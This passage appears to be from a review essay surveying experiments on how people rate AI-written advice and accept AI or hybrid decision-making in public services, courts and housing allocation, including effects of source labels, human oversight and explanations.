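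AI answers to political questions have compared well with live speech. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) took 520 answers that politicians, journalists and other panellists had given on the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer the same question as each speaker, given the opening paragraph of that speaker's Wikipedia article. Then 948 Britons rated real and AI answers under the real speakers' names, without knowing that an AI had written any of them.

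Participants rated the AI's answers as more coherent, more relevant and more likely to be the speaker's own words. In side-by-side comparisons, the effect sizes were 0.87 for coherence, 0.79 for relevance and only 0.28 for authenticity, on a scale where 1 would mean that every difference favoured the AI. Participants noticed when the researchers attached a real answer to the wrong speaker, so they weren't simply accepting any answer attributed to a famous person.

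The AI had some advantages. It could compose a tidy reply of about 200 words, whereas the panellists were speaking live on television and sometimes avoided the question. Herbold and colleagues examined 50 pairs that participants had judged different in content. In 14, only the AI addressed the question, and in two only the human did. In another 13, the AI took a different position from the person it was imitating, and the researchers estimate that about 13% of all the AI's answers did so. Readers can therefore find an answer authentic even when it misstates what the speaker thinks, which matters for any office where an AI drafts letters for an official to sign.

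Fluent style may explain part of the AI's advantage. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, makes this argument about their results. Meincke and colleagues found a smaller advantage after giving GPT-4 a columnist's reply to imitate, which would be consistent with this explanation, although their readers and dilemmas were also different. A housing applicant would be right to prefer a letter she can follow, but there is a risk that she will also take its clarity as evidence of sound reasoning.

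In *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT and three British lawyers answered 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. In two experiments, members of the public who weren't told the source of the advice said they would be more confident acting on ChatGPT's than on the lawyers'. ChatGPT's answers were shorter but used more complex language, and the researchers suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality.

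They did not check whether the advice was correct. One questioner misnamed a statute the "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated the name and explained the offence, while the lawyer guessed that the questioner meant a section of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. Another questioner wanted to put up a metal fence that the council had forbidden. ChatGPT advised complying with the council. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height rules needs no planning permission, and that the council can restrict its material or colour only in special cases, such as in a conservation area. A reader with no legal training probably could not tell which of these answers to trust.

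### The same words with a different name on them

In one of the two experiments by Schneiders and colleagues, 50 people saw the source of each answer and another 50 did not. Those who didn't see the source rated ChatGPT's advice about half a point higher than the human advice on a nine-point scale. Among those who did, the gap shrank to 0.12 and was no longer significant. The averages don't show that it shrank because people marked the AI down once they recognised it. The table below compares these averages with the corresponding ratings from Meincke and colleagues, which were calculated from their fitted model.

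| | Source hidden | Source shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical advice, AI (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.90 |
| Ethical advice, columnist (1 to 7) | 4.94 | 5.18 |
| Legal advice, AI (1 to 9) | 7.23 | 7.42 |
| Legal advice, lawyers (1 to 9) | 6.74 | 7.30 |

In both studies, revealing the source raised the human's ratings more than it lowered the AI's, and in the legal study it didn't lower the AI's at all. These comparisons are rough, because different people gave the ratings in each column and neither study set out to test this point. The evidence that the label changed the gap in the legal study is also weak (p = 0.04, and a second statistical test found a change barely more likely than not). But *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) summarises advertising research with a similar pattern, in which revealing the source narrowed the AI's lead without lowering the ratings of its work.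 People in such studies may be showing a preference for human experts more than an aversion to algorithms.

The difference matters because there can be good reasons to value a human name. Schneiders and colleagues point out that a lawyer risks her reputation, her licence and a negligence suit. A client therefore has more protection when he acts on her advice than when he acts on identical advice from ChatGPT. In the same way, the housing applicant can see from an official's signature that someone answers for the decision. A reader who rates the signed letter higher may be responding sensibly to that accountability, even though the reasons in the two letters are equally good.

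This defence doesn't work when people rate only the text. Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, asked 75 Czech lawyers and law students to score two short legal documents in which a tenant acknowledges a debt. Humans had written both. Half the participants saw the shorter document labelled as AI-generated and the longer one as human-crafted, and the other half saw the labels swapped. On a five-point scale, the documents averaged 4.69 for correctness with the human label and 4.21 with the AI label. For language quality, the averages were 4.55 and 3.97.

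Who wrote a document doesn't affect whether it meets the requirements of the Czech Civil Code, so at least the difference in correctness ratings is an error. One participant complained that the last paragraph of a supposedly AI-written document sounded "artificial", while noting that it contained the same information as the human one. Participants generally preferred the longer document, but the AI label removed its advantage in correctness ratings. The label seemed to influence students more than practising lawyers, although that difference wasn't significant.

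The study may exaggerate the effect a label would have in a law office. Every scoring question repeated the label, referring to either "the AI-generated document" or "the human-crafted document", which encouraged participants to look for a difference. The study also had no unlabelled version, so the results can't show whether the AI label lowered the scores or the human label raised them. Although participants gave lower scores to the documents labelled as AI-generated, 93% thought that full automation of this kind of document would be possible.

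Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested labels on public policy arguments and got a very different result. GPT-4o wrote four messages, which argued for geoengineering research, medicine imports, paying college athletes, and making social media platforms liable for content. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

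On average, the messages raised support for the policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose 1.04 points less among readers who saw the AI label than among those who saw the human label, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The label also did not significantly affect how accurate readers thought the message was or whether they would share it. Only older readers reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one, by about three points.

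This result can't prove that labels have no effect. The confidence interval allows for a penalty of up to 2.89 points, about 30% of the messages' average effect. When the researchers excluded people who hadn't believed the label, the estimated penalty grew to 1.82 points and was close to statistically significant (p = 0.063). They had also deliberately chosen policies on which few people have firm views. Still, messages with the AI label and messages with no label had almost identical results, and that comparison matters most for a law requiring AI texts to carry a label.

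People who see no label may still guess the source. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, 39% of the readers without a label thought a human had written the message and 31% thought an AI had. Garcia and colleagues showed 153 people answers to moral dilemmas and everyday questions, some written by humans and some by older models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family. They paid participants for identifying the source correctly, and participants were right 64% of the time with one model and 71% with the other. Overall, participants did not prefer the human answers, and in emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to save five others, they agreed more with the AI's. But they agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, regardless of who actually wrote them.

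Participants' beliefs about the source were not randomly assigned, so the cause could run in either direction. Some participants may have disagreed with an answer because they thought an AI wrote it, and others may have decided that an answer they disliked must be an AI's. Garcia and colleagues take the second possibility seriously, writing of "motivated belief". Hiding the source also doesn't fully remove the label effect, because if many readers suspect an AI, their blind ratings already include some of their feelings about AI. This is less of a concern in Aharoni and colleagues' study, where only seven of the 286 participants guessed that a machine had written anything before being told.

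### When a label changes the verdict

None of these experiments was designed to explain why the label mattered to Czech lawyers but hardly mattered to Americans reading about imported medicines. Several explanations are plausible, and all may be partly right.

One possible explanation is that the studies presented the labels differently. The lawyers, the people reading The Ethicist, and the people reading legal advice all saw some texts labeled as human and others labeled as AI, which makes authorship look like the point of the study. The Americans saw one message with one label or none, and could easily treat the author as a detail. An applicant who gets a single letter from the housing office is more like the Americans. If this explanation is right, a city that publishes AI and human decisions side by side would provoke a stronger reaction than one that discloses AI authorship in a line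 at the foot of each letter.

Another possible explanation is that the studies asked different questions. Gallegos and colleagues mainly measured whether readers changed their minds about a policy, and people can learn from an argument without trusting its author. Meincke and colleagues asked about advice on a personal problem, where it may matter more who gives it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Gallegos and colleagues also asked whether the message was accurate, a question close to Harasta and colleagues' question about correctness, and found no effect of the label there either.

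The effect of an AI label may also depend on the kind of text. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that factual, logical arguments are believable whoever makes them, and that a penalty for AI might appear if models wrote more personal, human-sounding appeals. The Czech results partly fit this. The label made a slightly bigger difference to ratings of language quality, which depend largely on taste, than to ratings of correctness. No participant criticised either document for failing to meet the legal requirements, whatever its label, probably because anyone could compare the text with the statute. This suggests that an AI label would reduce trust in the housing letter's reasons less if the letter cited points the applicant could check against a published scheme than if it said the office had weighed her circumstances "holistically".

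Older research on algorithms also found that the task matters. According to Schneiders and colleagues, a 2019 study by Logg and colleagues found that people often followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm, for instance in numerical estimates and forecasts. Other researchers have found that people are most averse to algorithms in moral decisions. Public policy involves both kinds of question. A resident might accept an AI's forecast of how many flats will fall empty next year but object to its view, in the same report, on whether children should come before pensioners.

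The results may also have changed over time, since familiarity with AI has grown quickly. Meincke and Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton, their business school's magazine, that they had collected their data in 2023 and 2025 and were curious whether the results would change now. Gallegos and colleagues collected their data in July 2024. All the texts came from models that are now well out of date, so newer models might do better with readers who don't know the source. Any change in the label effect is harder to guess, because people may have become more used to AI or more wary of it.

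### Advice that nobody has to follow

Most participants in these studies were members of the public who read a few paragraphs online for a small payment. They had no case file to check the reasons against and nothing to lose if the reasons were bad. Readers can ignore advice from Appiah or ChatGPT, but the refused applicant can't ignore the housing office. Testing whether she would accept an AI's right to refuse her requires experiments on who decides.

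The comparison closest to collective decision-making tested the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). Small groups in Britain wrote their opinions on disputed public questions, and the AI drafted a statement that it predicted the group would endorse. Members criticised the draft and the AI revised it. They preferred the AI's statements to those written by people acting as mediators about 56% of the time, and outside judges rated the AI's statements higher for clarity and fairness.

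This is better evidence about policy reasoning than a newspaper column provides, because the members disagreed and the statement had to be acceptable to both sides. A housing council could use such a system to find wording on priorities that both parents and pensioners could support. But the statement the members preferred described what the group thought, and they were free to reject it, so they didn't have to live with a ranking chosen by the AI.

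The blind results might tempt a city that wants residents to accept an AI's reasoning to delay or omit disclosure of the source. Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations might present AI and human recommendations together and let people consider the arguments before learning the sources, though they warn that this raises questions about manipulation. Delaying disclosure for a few minutes in a consultation seems harmless if everyone knows about it beforehand. But if an office sent out refusals without saying that an AI wrote them, applicants would lack a fact they need to judge whether the office had the right to decide as it did.

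Herbold and colleagues asked participants about using AI in public debates before and after telling them which debate answers were AI-generated. More than 90% of the survey responses stayed the same. Participants who changed their minds tended to become more favourable to AI in debates and more convinced that it needs regulation. Over 85% of participants wanted any use of AI to be made explicit, although the AI's debate answers had scored higher on average than the panellists' own.

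## Experiments on who decides: AI, human or both

The refused applicant may find the housing office's reasons sensible and still object that a computer program had no right to refuse her. To study that objection, researchers keep the decision the same and change who makes it. Suppose 300 people read about a family that was refused a flat because it had 62 points and the last successful family had 65. Researchers randomly split the readers into three equal groups. One group reads that an official decided, another that an AI decided, and the third that an AI made a recommendation and an official approved it. Everyone then rates how fair the decision was. Because the split is random, the groups should be similar in age, politics and attitudes to technology. If their average ratings clearly differ, the likely cause is who they were told made the decision.

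The weak point of this simple vignette experiment is that readers fill in whatever the text leaves out. Someone who reads that an AI decided may also assume that the decision took two seconds, or that nobody will answer the phone if the family complains. Researchers can't control those assumptions even when they keep the described decision the same, and some researchers deliberately change several things at once.

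### The European budget and German wind farms

Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, modelled their study of wind power on an experiment that two of them published in 2020. In that experiment, 572 members of a German volunteer panel read a short text about how the European Union divides its annual budget, and all saw the same pie chart of the result. One group read that EU politicians decide the budget, as they do now. A second group read about an AI that would decide it alone, using all available data, and a third about an AI that would suggest a budget for politicians to pass.

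Participants then answered questions about all three kinds of legitimacy. For input, they rated whether citizens could take part in the decision and influence it. For throughput, they rated whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. For output, they rated whether the process would achieve aims such as protecting the environment and, separately, whether they accepted and agreed with the decision.

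The wind power study used nearly the same questions. In the summer of 2022, 1,205 Germans read about choosing land for new turbines. In the hybrid version, an AI proposed areas using technical data and data on local acceptance, and a regional authority approved them. In the all-human version, a citizens' council proposed the areas and the same authority approved them. The table shows how much each arrangement's ratings differed from the all-human version's, on five-point scales.

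| | Budget: AI alone | Budget: AI suggests, politicians decide | Wind: AI proposes, officials decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: citizens had a say | −0.49 | −0.26 | −0.23 |
| Throughput: the process was fair | −0.35 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Output: it would achieve its aims | −0.22 | −0.08 | +0.01 |
| Output: I accept the decision | −0.35 | +0.03 | −0.06 |

All four differences for the AI alone are statistically significant. For the two hybrids, only the differences in input are.

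The gap between the two studies' results is explained by who made the decision. The large penalties in 2020 went to the AI that decided alone, and the later study had no such version. The two hybrids got almost identical ratings, so there is no sign that Germans had become more accepting of AI by 2022, or that they mind it less for turbines than for budgets. Both studies predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they can't show how people feel now that many of them use such systems every day.

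Input ratings probably dropped because participants were answering something close to a factual question, not because they were prejudiced against machines. Citizens do have less influence over a budget if the politicians they elected no longer set it. Even the politicians scored only 1.90 out of 5 on this measure. In the wind study, the human version included a citizens' council, which German planners don't routinely use. Lünich and colleagues accept that the gap between the hybrid and an ordinary planning office might have been smaller.

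The researchers had predicted that people would expect better results from an AI, but the output ratings showed the opposite. Participants agreed less with the same pie chart when an AI alone had produced it. If a city handed its housing allocations to an AI, residents might therefore like the results less, even if the allocations improved.

Participants also didn't picture the arrangements quite as the researchers had described them. Those who read about the AI deciding alone still rated the politicians' role at 2.63 out of 5. Many evidently assumed that someone in Brussels was supervising it, so the ratings may understate people's reaction to an unsupervised AI.

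The wind study also tested whether an emergency makes AI more acceptable. Half the participants read a quotation from Germany's economics minister, Robert Habeck, who described energy as a weapon in the conflict with Russia. Reading it made no significant difference to how they rated the hybrid version compared with the human one. This is weak evidence about emergencies in general, because Germans were already worried about gas supplies that summer, and participants who didn't read the quotation probably had the same threat in mind.

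### How much the human has to do

In a hybrid system, an official might study every case or approve most of the AI's decisions with little review. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) tested these two kinds of hybrid separately in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*. They recruited 1,598 Americans online and assigned each to one of four arrangements. In the first, a human analysed the case and decided. In the second, the human received an AI's assessment but always did a separate analysis. In the third, the human usually relied on the AI and only sometimes looked into the case. In the fourth, the AI decided and nobody could override it.

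Each participant read about the same arrangement in three settings: sending police to areas with a high predicted risk of violent crime, admitting pupils to a school by their chance of graduating, and placing refugees where they were likely to find work. The texts did not mention outcomes. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

| | Human alone | AI, with full human analysis | AI, with occasional human analysis | AI alone |
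|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

People thought decisions were fairest when the human used the AI but still did all the work, which is also the most expensive arrangement. An authority that wants to save staff time would be more interested in the arrangement in the third column, whose overall rating did not differ significantly from that of a human deciding alone. This should worry anyone who relies on public acceptance as a safeguard, because an official who rarely opens a file leaves the AI to decide in practice. Participants did object for school admissions, where the human alternative was a whole admissions board.

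In policing, the human had no advantage over the AI. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest this reflects lost trust in American police after repeated abuses, including the murder of George Floyd. People compare an AI with the particular humans they have in mind, so whether they see the same software as an improvement or an insult could depend on the office that uses it.

Participants in the study seem to have disliked full automation for some reason other than expected mistakes. They rated how accurate they thought each procedure was, and their ratings for the AI alone (4.83) and the human alone (4.90) did not differ significantly. When the researchers adjusted the fairness ratings for perceived accuracy, the advantage of the closely supervised AI shrank considerably, but the disadvantage of the AI alone hardly changed. So participants seem to have liked close supervision partly because they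 expected fewer errors. The adjustment isn't proof, since perceived accuracy was itself an opinion that participants gave after rating fairness. Still, it suggests that a city couldn't remove the objection to full automation just by publishing a better accuracy score.

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) seem at first to have found the reverse in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*. In their conjoint experiment, 2,143 British respondents repeatedly chose between two systems for processing visas or residents' parking permits, with the systems' features varied at random. The researchers compared thousands of choices to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered the chance that people would pick a system.

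Raising the human share of a visa decision from 0% to 75% made people 4 percentage points more likely to choose a system. Raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 99% made them 18 points more likely to choose it, and raising the cost of each application from £10 to £1,000 made them 20 points less likely. For parking permits, accuracy and cost also mattered far more than the human share.

These figures depend heavily on the ranges the researchers picked. Going from 80% to 99% accuracy cuts errors from one in five to one in a hundred, which almost anyone would want. But it isn't clear what an official would do to make 25% of a decision about one parking permit, so respondents may have paid little attention to the human share. Every option also included AI, so nobody could choose an all-human office.

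The respondents also read that a given percentage of the decisions were "correct", but weren't told who had checked them or against what. This may not matter for a parking permit that depends on an address, but there is no correct answer to check against when deciding whether children should come before pensioners.

Horvath and colleagues found little evidence that more human involvement made up for a system's other faults, such as low accuracy or the lack of an appeals process, although they had expected it to.

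### Judges who take advice from a computer

Courts are a harder test because a judge's authority rests so much on personal judgment. *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,800 Americans, split equally among Black, Hispanic and White participants. Half read about a bail decision and half about a sentencing decision. The judge relied on expertise alone, an AI tool alone, or both.

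These judges scored 3.32, 3.24 and 3.14 on a five-point scale of legitimacy, and 3.44, 3.35 and 3.21 for procedural justice. All the differences are statistically significant but small, perhaps partly because most of the questions were about judges in general, such as whether they are fair and impartial. One story about one judge is unlikely to change that opinion much.

Participants reacted far more strongly when they described the judge in the story. They chose words from a list, and the judge's score was the number of positive words, such as "honesty", minus the number of negative words, such as "biased". The judge who used only expertise averaged 7.20, the one who also consulted AI 5.59, and the one who relied on AI 1.41. The last gap is about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind. People may therefore lose respect for an official who defers to a machine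 well before they lose faith in the institution.

Fine and colleagues emphasise that Black participants were more open to AI in court, but the effect of using AI on legitimacy did not differ significantly between racial groups. Black participants rated the judges as more legitimate across all three versions taken together. For procedural justice, the differences depended on both the group and the type of hearing. It would be premature to tell a court that AI will win over people who distrust the court.

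*The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* reports a survey experiment in Kenya in which using an AI adviser did not hurt people's views of the court. The 2,246 participants were representative of the country by age, gender and region. In one story, a rule meant to prevent injuries forbids riding a bodaboda, or motorcycle taxi, inside a shopping mall. A man rides one in to stop a violent attack. The court then decides whether he broke the rule, guided by research from either "a legal researcher" or "a special computer program".

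In *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?*, participants rated the legitimacy of rulings on a five-point scale. The average was 3.51 when a human had done the research and 3.49 when a program had. The data were about 25 times more probable if the source of the research made no difference than if it did, which is stronger evidence than merely failing to find an effect. The court's decision mattered more. Rulings that followed the rule's purpose averaged 3.59, and rulings that followed its wording averaged 3.40.

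Kenyans may be more open to such help because their courts have a backlog of about half a million cases. But the American tool informed a decision about a person's freedom, whereas the Kenyan program did background research on what a rule means. The Kenyan versions also differed by only a few words in the middle of a sentence, which some participants may have missed. Giving the same vignettes to people in both countries could separate these explanations.

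### Faster service and less control

The experiments so far have mainly compared deciders described in fairly neutral terms. Governments usually introduce AI with promises of speed and savings, and Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested the effects of such promises. They showed about 1,200 people in the UK three vignettes each, on tax returns, welfare claims and bail. Some vignettes described the work of human officials, and others described an AI that did the job faster and more cheaply. The rest described the same benefits but added a warning that the state had become unable to manage without the AI, that nobody could tell how it reached its decisions, or that people had no practical way to challenge them.

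On a seven-point scale, trust in government rose from 3.21 with human officials to 3.71 with the efficient AI, but the feeling of having lost control over it also rose, from 4.14 to 4.50. With any of the three warnings, trust fell below its level with human officials, and the feeling of lost control rose to about 5.4. Between 66% and 71% of respondents then wanted the state to use less AI.

Wuttke and colleagues explain this with principal-agent theory, which is about people delegating tasks to someone they can't fully monitor. They warn of "failure by success", in which early gains encourage governments to rely on AI until the public notices what it has given up. The experiment is consistent with this but doesn't show it happening, because respondents spent a few minutes reading the warnings and didn't live through the change.

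The rise in trust is also hard to attribute to AI. In the welfare vignette, human officials took four to six weeks, lost track of documents and disagreed with one another, while the AI often approved simple claims within a day. Half of the trust measure was a question about whether the government makes "quick and good decisions". Respondents who had just read about a fast service would agree more, and a vignette about a well-staffed human office might have had the same effect.

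The warnings have a similar problem. One ended with progress turning into "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", but no version described a human office with equally bad faults. Respondents might have been just as alarmed by officials who gave no reasons and ignored complaints. The experiment shows that people care about these faults once they hear of them, but not how much worse they think the faults are in an AI.

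### Applying a rule and choosing one

Earlier research found that people dislike leaving moral decisions to AI. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports studies on moral compliance, which means upholding moral rules that somebody else has already settled. An AI in this role might check a clothing company's suppliers for forced labour, but it would not decide whether forced labour is wrong.

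Across five studies, participants rated AI inspectors more positively than human ones. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to people suspecting human inspectors, but not AI, of ulterior motives such as money or loyalty to a colleague. This fits the policing result, where the AI matched a human whom many Americans had reason to distrust.

Their research is about consumers and companies, so it may not carry over to government, where whoever applies a rule must also have the right to do so. The firm that sells an AI may also be greedy even though the AI isn't. But the distinction would still be useful to the housing office. Residents might let an AI add up points under the council's scheme and catch an official who gave a cousin ten extra, but still refuse to let it decide how many points to give for a child.

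The line between making policy and applying it is less clear in practice. If the scheme gives extra points for "serious" overcrowding, somebody has to decide whether five people in two rooms counts as serious, and an AI that decides this is making a small part of the policy.

### When the decision costs money

In all these experiments, participants judged decisions that didn't affect them. A few researchers have instead let an algorithm, or a rule that an algorithm designed, decide how much money participants take home.

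In 2022, Koster and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people play an investment game online. Players started with unequal sums and chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew and was then shared out. Human designers wrote some of the sharing rules, and an AI developed another by learning what players tended to vote for. The AI's rule reduced the initial inequality and gave less to players who could have contributed but didn't. When players tried two rules and then voted between them, the AI's rule won a majority.

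People in this experiment voted on a policy after playing a short game under it, so their vote was something like consent. But the rule applied to everyone in the same way, so the result doesn't show that they would accept an AI's ruling on an individual case. The AI also gave no reasons, though players could judge the rule by what it paid them.

In an experiment by the economists Chugunova and Luhan, participants earned money by doing tasks, and either a human or an algorithm then redistributed it. More than 60% preferred to have the algorithm decide, yet participants judged the decisions more favourably when a human had made them. Their satisfaction depended mostly on their own earnings and on whether the split matched some recognisable idea of fairness.

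This result only partly agrees with the vignette studies. People liked the algorithm's decisions less, as readers of the European budget story did, but they had chosen the algorithm in advance, which few of those readers would have predicted. A survey that asked only about the choice of decider would have missed how people felt about the decisions. The stakes were also low. A participant who thought the split unfair lost a few pounds, while an applicant who loses a flat may have to tell her children they are staying with their grandmother for another year.

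### Stakes, discretion and the human share

The experiments used different scales, so the table below gives their effects as points on a common scale from 0 to 100. It shows how far each arrangement's fairness or legitimacy rating differed from that of a human working without AI.

| | Human decides with help from AI | AI decides, or a human simply follows it |
|---|---|---|
| EU budget | −1.8 | −8.7 |
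| Wind farm sites | −0.3 | not tested |
| Policing, schools and refugees | +5.2 with full human analysis, −0.8 with occasional analysis | −4.2 |
| American bail and sentencing | −2.3 | −5.8 |
| Kenyan court rulings | −0.5 | not tested |

The questions' wording also varied, so small differences between rows mean little. The difference between columns is more reliable because it appears within every experiment that tested both arrangements. Keeping a human in charge removes most of the penalty, and if people believe the human really studies the case, the hybrid can do better than the human alone.

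Higher stakes don't consistently produce a larger penalty for AI. The penalty was smaller in the American courts than in the European budget experiment, even though prison is worse than an unwelcome budget. Comparisons within a single study are safer, but their results are mixed. Participants described judges who used AI in harsher words for sentencing than for bail, but the effect on legitimacy was no larger. In the study by Horvath and colleagues, a mostly human decision raised support by 4 points for visas and 3 points for parking permits that depended on location. The parking result falls short of the usual threshold for significance, and the two figures are too close to show that people want more human involvement for visas than for parking permits.

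Only Horvath and colleagues directly varied how much discretion officials had. They described some parking permits as depending on need and caring responsibilities, which gave officials a lot of freedom. The results show no clear demand for more human judgment in these cases, even though a human can understand an unusual family. A 75% human share raised support by 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that people preferred to cap the human share at 25%, but this rests on a 4-point effect that is also not significant by the usual standard.

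If the finding holds up, the explanation may be that discretion helps some applicants and hurts others. A mother with a disabled son may want an official who can see that her case is special, while a neighbour who filled in the same form but has no special circumstances may prefer a machine that doesn't take them into account. Their preferences could easily average out to near zero.

### An AI described in one sentence

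Hermstrüwer and Langenbach defend their use of vignettes by citing earlier validation research, in which choices between described cases closely matched real behaviour. They also asked participants whether they would want each procedure if it affected them personally, and participants gave much the same answers as they did for the public in general. But participants only imagined being refused, and people who are actually refused may react differently.

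A bigger limitation for studying how people judge AI reasoning is that the AI in most of these vignettes gives no reasons for its decisions. The Kenyan study called it "a special computer program". In the European budget experiment, participants were told that it used all available data to produce the best results, but not what "best" meant. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach deliberately kept the description of their algorithm vague because the public rarely knows how such systems work. That is reasonable for studying attitudes to automation, but it gave participants no argument to agree or disagree with.

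These experiments measure whether people will grant an AI the right to decide before they have heard anything from it. In the blind comparisons of ethical and legal advice, by contrast, readers saw the AI's reasons in full, but the AI had no power over them. Together, the two sets of results don't show that people will accept an AI's refusal if its letter is good enough and an official signs it. A persuasive letter might weaken an applicant's objection to an AI decider, or strengthen it if she feels that a machine is talking her out of her home.

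A better test would give people a decision that leaves them worse off, along with the AI's actual reasons for it. Some would be told that an AI had decided and others that an official had, and the quality of the reasons would vary independently of who decided. If people still accepted a decision more readily from an official with bad reasons than from an AI with good ones, a city could not win acceptance for the AI's decisions just by improving its explanations.

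## Experiments on explanation, voice and the right to appeal

A city that has already bought its housing AI can't do much about residents who would rather have a human decide. It can still choose how to explain a refusal, whether an official checks it, whether the applicant can appeal, who answers for mistakes, and how much say residents get. Researchers have tested each of these, along with the effect of a decision in the applicant's favour, which the city can't give everyone.

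### Reasons or source code

The city could be open about its AI in two different ways. It could publish the source code, the training data and the minutes of the meetings where councillors set the AI's goals, or it could give its reasons, telling the applicant why it refused her and who is responsible. Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, cite a proposal by de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht that justifications alone could be enough for people to see an algorithm's decisions as legitimate. On this view, full openness can backfire. Few applicants can read code, the useful facts get lost among thousands of pages, and councillors with an audience may not dare to ask the basic questions about software that matter most.

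Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, used two stories to test how access to an algorithm and an explanation of its decision affect trust. In one, the government refuses a visa, a decision that leaves officials little discretion. In the other, it suspects someone of welfare fraud, which leaves them a lot. Explanation affected trust more than access did, and some of the effect carried over to the human decision-maker, but the effects weren't consistent across the two stories. Fang and colleagues repeated the study in 2025, and FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. Explanation raised trust again, but this time access to the algorithm mattered too.

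A tenants' group or a journalist can also find a fault in published code, even if no applicant ever opens it. Trust ratings don't measure this benefit.

### A good letter from a machine, an empty one from an official

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) came close to testing whether people would accept a decision more readily from an official with bad reasons than from an AI with good ones. The study showed 4,250 Germans, representative by age, gender and education, three letters from public authorities. The letters concerned an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a student applying for a master's course. Some participants saw letters signed by an official, and others saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

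Each letter also gave one of five explanations. In the daycare case, the shortest told the mother only that the city had no place for her child. The second added that the city allocates places under "the applicable regulations", which would be true of any lawful decision and so didn't explain this one. The third gave the general rule, which was based on capacity and closeness to home. The last two gave the rule and also addressed her own case. One said the centres she had named were full, and the other said she might have got an offer if she had considered centres further away.

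The table shows how fair participants thought each letter was compared with a signed letter that gave no reasons, in points on a seven-point scale. The figures come from the researchers' statistical model and combine all three cases.

| | Signed by an official | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 | −0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.40 | −0.28 |
| General rule | +0.34 | −0.10 |
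| Rule, and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 |
| Rule, and the cause in this case | +0.82 | +0.64 |

By these estimates, an automated letter with reasons about the individual case scored higher than an official's letter with only general reasons or none. When both gave the same reasons, the official's letter still scored higher, but individual reasons cut the gap from 0.58 points to about 0.2. In the asylum and university cases, the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant.

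This finding is encouraging for a city willing to explain its decisions, but the researchers wrote the reasons themselves and kept them simple. When an AI weighs four hundred variables, the causes of its decision may be too complex to state in one sentence, and any one-sentence explanation it gives may be false.

The second row of the table is more worrying. The empty sentence about regulations produced about a quarter of the improvement that a specific cause did in automated letters, and almost half in signed letters. In the university case, participants thought a signed letter with the empty sentence was as fair as one with individual reasons. They thought it was fairer than one that stated the actual rule, perhaps because a stated rule gives readers something to disagree with.

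*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on a system that the police use to give citizens recommendations. Explanations "in any form" raised trust, including trust-related behaviour. The researchers suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. If so, a rise in trust after a city rewrites its letters to applicants doesn't show that the new reasons are any good. To test whether the reasons themselves raised trust, the city would have to send some applicants a letter of the same length that explains nothing.

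### Someone to check the machine

Waldman and Martin varied several features of a decision at once to compare their effects. They asked 599 people on an American crowdsourcing site to rate 30 short cases each. The decisions ranged from which potholes to fix to whom to release on parole. In every case, a review had found that between 10% and 50% of the decisions were wrong. About half the participants read about a computer program and the rest about human decision-makers. Participants used a slider from −100 to 100 to show how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate.

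| Change in the case | Program decides | Humans decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more wrong decisions in every hundred | −10.8 | −14.8 |
| Data from people's web browsing, not collected for the purpose | −8.3 | −22.8 |
| Parole instead of potholes | −13.6 | −9.8 |
| A professional oversees the program, instead of citizens only getting notice of it | +11.1 | not tested |
| Neither notice nor oversight, instead of notice | −23.0 | not tested |

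Participants were more forgiving of a program's mistakes than of a human's. They also minded much less when a program used browsing data. (The article's introduction says that the source of the data made no difference, but its results show a clear one.)

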